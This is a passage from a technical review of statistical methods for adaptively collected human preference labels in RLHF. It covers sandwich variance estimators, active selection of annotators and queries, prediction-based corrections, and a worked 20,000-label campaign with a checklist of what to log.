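Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 50 rounds. Outcomes depended on how many treatments a user had recently received, which the fitted model left out. With 500 users, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary sandwich estimator covered the target 93.3% of the time when the rule was gentle and the omitted effect small, but only 45.9% when the rule was steep and the effect large. Coverage with the adaptive sandwich estimator was 95.5% and 95.25% in the same two settings. With 50 users, its coverage was 90.9% when the rule was steep and the effect large.

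If the fitted model is correct, V is zero and the two variances agree in the limit. When annotators differ, this result requires the model to give the right population-average choice probability for every query, and the query-selection rule to ignore each annotator's own earlier labels. A rule that tailors queries to the person sends different kinds of people different queries, so a population-average probability that is right for everyone together may be wrong for those who see a particular pair.

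### How well annotators fit the theory

In some respects this theory suits labelling better than the results for a single stream of queries do. It lets an annotator's later prompts and labels depend on earlier queries, so it covers conversations that build on the chosen reply, standards that drift and people who get tired. Leiner and colleagues write that it doesn't allow separate adaptive decisions for each individual, which is slightly too strict. The rule's settings have to come from pooled data, but it can choose based on a person's current state, including a summary of their recent answers.

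The number of annotators is a harder problem. The theorem's guarantee holds as that number grows without limit, but Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors. Even with only three parameters in the simulated model, 50 users were too few for accurate coverage in the hardest setting.

The theory also assumes that everyone has the same T rounds, whereas one annotator may label 50 pairs and another 5,000. An analyst could record "absent" as the outcome for rounds that someone missed, but T would then be 5,000 with perhaps 40 people, and the theory assumes many people and few rounds. Limiting everyone to the same modest number of queries would fit the theory better.

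Recording absences also allows for dropout, but it doesn't recover the preferences of annotators who leave. Suppose 80% of annotators stay and choose model A's response 62.5% of the time, while the other 20% leave almost at once and would have chosen it 50% of the time. The population's win rate for model A is 60%, but the win rate in the labels converges to about 62.5%.

The query rule must also vary smoothly with its settings and give every available query at least a fixed minimum probability, which Zhang and colleagues call the greatest limitation of their work. Given the settings, it must choose each annotator's query independently. A platform that removes a pair from the queue once someone has labelled it breaks this condition. If developers retrain the language model between rounds, the responses depend on everyone's labels, so the campaign again needs a pool of responses generated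 beforehand.

Finally, the target depends on the limiting query rule, not on an evaluation distribution that the analyst chose. Exact weights would make it depend on the chosen distribution instead, but the 2022 theorem doesn't cover scores that contain the query probabilities. Zhang and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Choosing annotators as well as queries

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the annotator and the query together. In their model, all annotators share one reward function, but each has a known reliability β for each category of prompt, such as economics or music. With reliability included, p = σ(βθᵀz), and the D-optimal rule picks the pair and annotator that maximise

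β²p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀÎ⁻¹z,

where p̂ is the estimate of p and Î now includes the reliabilities.

Their first theorem is that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. For a contrast u, a label from an annotator with reliability β carries information proportional to β²σ(βu)(1 − σ(βu)). The information peaks at βu = 2.4, when the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time. For a contrast of 3, an annotator with reliability 0.8 therefore provides about five times as much information as one with reliability 2. The second annotator almost always picks the better response, so their labels reveal little about how much better it is. Near a tie, the more reliable annotator is always more informative.

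The second theorem shows that θ̂ has a normal limit whose variance is the inverse of the information under the best mix of pairs and annotators. If the model is correct, the standard interval is therefore valid for this rule in large samples. The determinant of the limiting information is at least as large as under a rule that actively selects only the pairs or only the annotators. A separate lemma gives a confidence set under adaptive selection, but its constants are unspecified.

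Liu and colleagues report better reward estimates and better best-of-N choices than existing methods on several preference datasets, including Anthropic's and PRISM. These comparisons measure accuracy and don't test the intervals' coverage.

Developers have to estimate the reliabilities from earlier labels, and the variance in the theorem leaves out the error in those estimates. The theorem also lets the number of labels grow while the pool of pairs and annotators stays finite, so the rule must eventually ask the same people about the same pairs again. The theory treats each answer as a fresh random draw, but an annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it adds no information. Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal selection continues to reduce uncertainty about pairs whose better response is already clear.

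In Liu and colleagues' model, everyone has the same reward function, so a non-lawyer's label on a law question is useful only because its noise makes the size of a contrast easier to estimate. Their suggestion that people from other fields can provide valuable insights, and that law questions should therefore not go only to lawyers, goes further than the model supports.

If people differ in values, the choice of annotators changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose 80% of a population prefers a long answer to a short one by a contrast of 1, and the other 20% prefers the short answer by 1. With randomly chosen annotators, the long answer wins 63.9% of the time. A minority with different tastes can look unreliable, so the rule would tend to avoid it when two answers are nearly tied. If only 5% of queries go to the minority, the long answer wins 70.8% of the time, and more labels make the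 estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 63.9%.

An analyst can correct for this by including the annotator in the weight. The weight is then the evaluation probability of the pair and annotator, divided by the probability that the campaign chose them. In this example, each minority label would count 4 times and each majority label 0.84 times. The correction requires every annotator in the target population to have a positive chance of selection. A rule that always picks the most informative pair and annotator doesn't meet this requirement.

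### Using predictions to save labels

A language model acting as a judge can predict many human choices. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use predictions of this kind to decide which items need labels, and then correct the predictions with the labels they collect. Applied to a pool of N pairs, the method labels pair q with a known probability c(q). Let f(q) be the predicted label, and let ξ(q) be 1 if the campaign labels the pair and 0 otherwise. The estimated win rate is

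(1/N) Σ_q [f(q) + (ξ(q)/c(q))(Y(q) − f(q))].

As with the predictions that Leiner and colleagues add to their scores, errors in f cancel on average, here because ξ(q)/c(q) averages 1. For pairs drawn independently from one population, the variance is

(1/N)[Var(Y) + E((Y − f)²(1/c − 1))].

To make this small for a given budget, c should be proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. The method also works for logistic regression and other models fitted by minimising a convex loss. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical inference on survey, census and protein data.

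The gains may be smaller for preference labels, because people's choices are partly random. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 on 60% of the prompts and 0.15 on the rest, for an overall win rate of 60%. If the pool is much larger than the labelling budget, predictions that match these probabilities exactly cut the variance by 56%. Choosing which pairs to label reduces the remaining variance by less than 1%, because the labels are about equally noisy on both kinds of prompt.

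A poor predictor leaves the target unchanged but widens the interval. If the judge got both probabilities backwards, predicting 0.1 and 0.85, the interval under random sampling would be 1.7 times as wide as without predictions. A confidently wrong judge does more harm under active selection, because the pairs with the largest errors would rarely get a label. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. If half the budget is spread uniformly, every pair's labelling probability is at least half the uniform rate, so the variance from prediction errors is at most about twice what uniform sampling would give.

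*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) tunes the sampling rule and keeps a normal limit for the estimate if the tuned setting converges. Its proof shows that tuning changes the estimate by an amount that tends to zero, but a normal limit requires that change to shrink faster than 1/√n. This should hold if the tuning uses separate data.

In the sequential version, the predictor and the sampling rule are updated as labels arrive. Each term still has the correct mean conditional on past data, but the theorem also requires the average conditional variance to converge. A poor but stable predictor therefore only widens the interval, while one that keeps changing could also prevent the estimate from being asymptotically normal. The theorem also requires items and their labels to be independent draws, so it doesn't cover annotators with stable tastes who label more than one item.

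*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a different quantity, the probability that a response from a new policy beats one from a reference policy. The labelled pairs contain only responses from the reference policy. The doubly robust estimator averages a preference model's predictions over the new policy's responses, then adds the model's errors on the labelled pairs, reweighted by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. It converges to the target if either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are correct. If the preference model is poor, its accuracy depends heavily on the probability ratios, which can be extreme for long responses.

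*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction when fitting the reward model. It starts with the usual loss, subtracts the loss that an auxiliary model predicts for the observed pairs, and adds the loss that model predicts for new pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, these two terms cancel on average, so even a poor auxiliary model leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged.

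The interval's width is less certain. Ye and colleagues prove that their method reduces the variance, apart from a remainder that includes the square of the auxiliary model's largest error. If that error doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, the theorem doesn't guarantee a narrower interval. The method also gives no gain in large samples when the simple reward model is correct, because its average score is then zero on every pair, so the auxiliary model has nothing to explain.

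### A campaign of 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often model A's responses beat model B's on a fixed pool of prompts, and can afford 20,000 labels. The developer draws 200 annotators at random from the population whose preferences matter, and each labels 100 pairs. Ten of each annotator's pairs are drawn at random from the evaluation distribution, giving 2,000 reserved labels. An adaptive rule chooses the other 90 to improve the reward model.

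Suppose A wins 60% of the reserved comparisons and two labels from the same annotator have correlation 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 1.45/2,000) = 0.026,

or about 2.6 percentage points. This interval rests on the ordinary central limit theorem for 200 independent annotator averages. It doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, a shared reward function or a stable query rule.

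It does require that the adaptive queries have no effect on the reserved answers. Asking the ten reserved queries first guarantees this and limits the damage from dropout, but the result describes annotators who have just started. Scattering the reserved queries through the campaign includes tired and experienced annotators too, but the analyst must then assume that the adaptive queries don't influence later answers, or use a variance like that of Zhang and colleagues.

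The alternative is to weight all 20,000 labels. Suppose each query comes from the evaluation distribution with probability 10% and from the adaptive rule otherwise. No weight e(q)/pₜ(q) then exceeds 10. Let k be the factor by which the weights increase the variance of one label. The covariance between two labels from one annotator is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, so the margin is

1.96 × √((0.24k + 99 × 0.012)/20,000).

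| Labels used | Variance factor k | 95% margin, percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 reserved | 1 | 2.6 | Theorem |
| All 20,000, if the adaptive rule matches the evaluation distribution | 1 | 1.7 | Analogy |
| All 20,000, uneven queries | 4.6 | 2.1 | Analogy |
| All 20,000, worst case | 10 | 2.6 | Analogy |

At best, the 18,000 extra labels reduce the margin from 2.6 to 1.7 points. Even unlimited labels from the same 200 people would leave a margin of 1.5, because the differences between annotators remain. A formula that treated all 20,000 labels as independent would give a margin of 0.7, but the resulting interval would cover the true win rate only about 58% of the time, even if every query were random.

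The last three rows are justified only by analogy, because no theorem discussed here covers returning annotators together with exact weights. The argument is that if earlier queries don't affect an annotator's later answers, exact weights give the score the same average under any query rule, so the matrix V in the 2022 theory should be zero and clustering by annotator should be enough. A rigorous proof would need the extension that Zhang and colleagues left open.

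Predictions can also narrow the interval from the reserved labels. If a judge fixed before the campaign correctly predicted the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.15 from the earlier example, the margin would fall from 2.6 to 2.0 points. It would fall to 1.7 if the total variance dropped by 56%, but predictions about pairs don't remove the differences between annotators. The central limit theorem still applies to the annotator averages of the prediction errors. A reward model trained on the 18,000 adaptive labels could replace the judge, but those labels came from the same 200 people, so independence would hold only approximately.

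The same 2,000 reserved labels would give a margin of 4.0 points if they came from 40 people, and 2.1 points if they came from 2,000. They are also enough to fit a small model, such as one with coefficients for length and number of facts, using standard errors clustered by annotator. They can't provide intervals for arbitrary contrasts among 4,096 features. The adaptive labels are still useful for training the reward model.

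### What the campaign has to log

The reserved interval requires recording only who gave each label, whether the query came from the random draw, and who failed to answer. Weighting requires many more records, including query probabilities, which developers may be unable to reconstruct after replacing the model that produced them. The table lists what to save at the time of each query.

| Record | Use |
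|---|---|
| Annotator identifier and method of recruitment | Clustering, and defining the population |
| Time and order of every query, including skipped ones, and the date anyone left | Checking for fatigue, drift and dropout |
| Both responses as shown, with their positions | Refitting the model and checking for position effects |
| Whether the query was reserved or adaptive | Separating the random sample |
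| Probability of the chosen pair and of the chosen annotator | Exact weights |
| The pool of available pairs, and enough of the rule to recompute probabilities for pairs not asked | Variances that average over possible queries |
| Settings of the query rule at each update, and the labels used to fit them | The adaptive sandwich variance |
| Version and sampling settings of the language model that wrote each response | Reference-policy probabilities |
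| Any prediction made before the label arrived | Prediction-based corrections |
| Labels removed afterwards, with the reason | Checking whether filtering changed the target |
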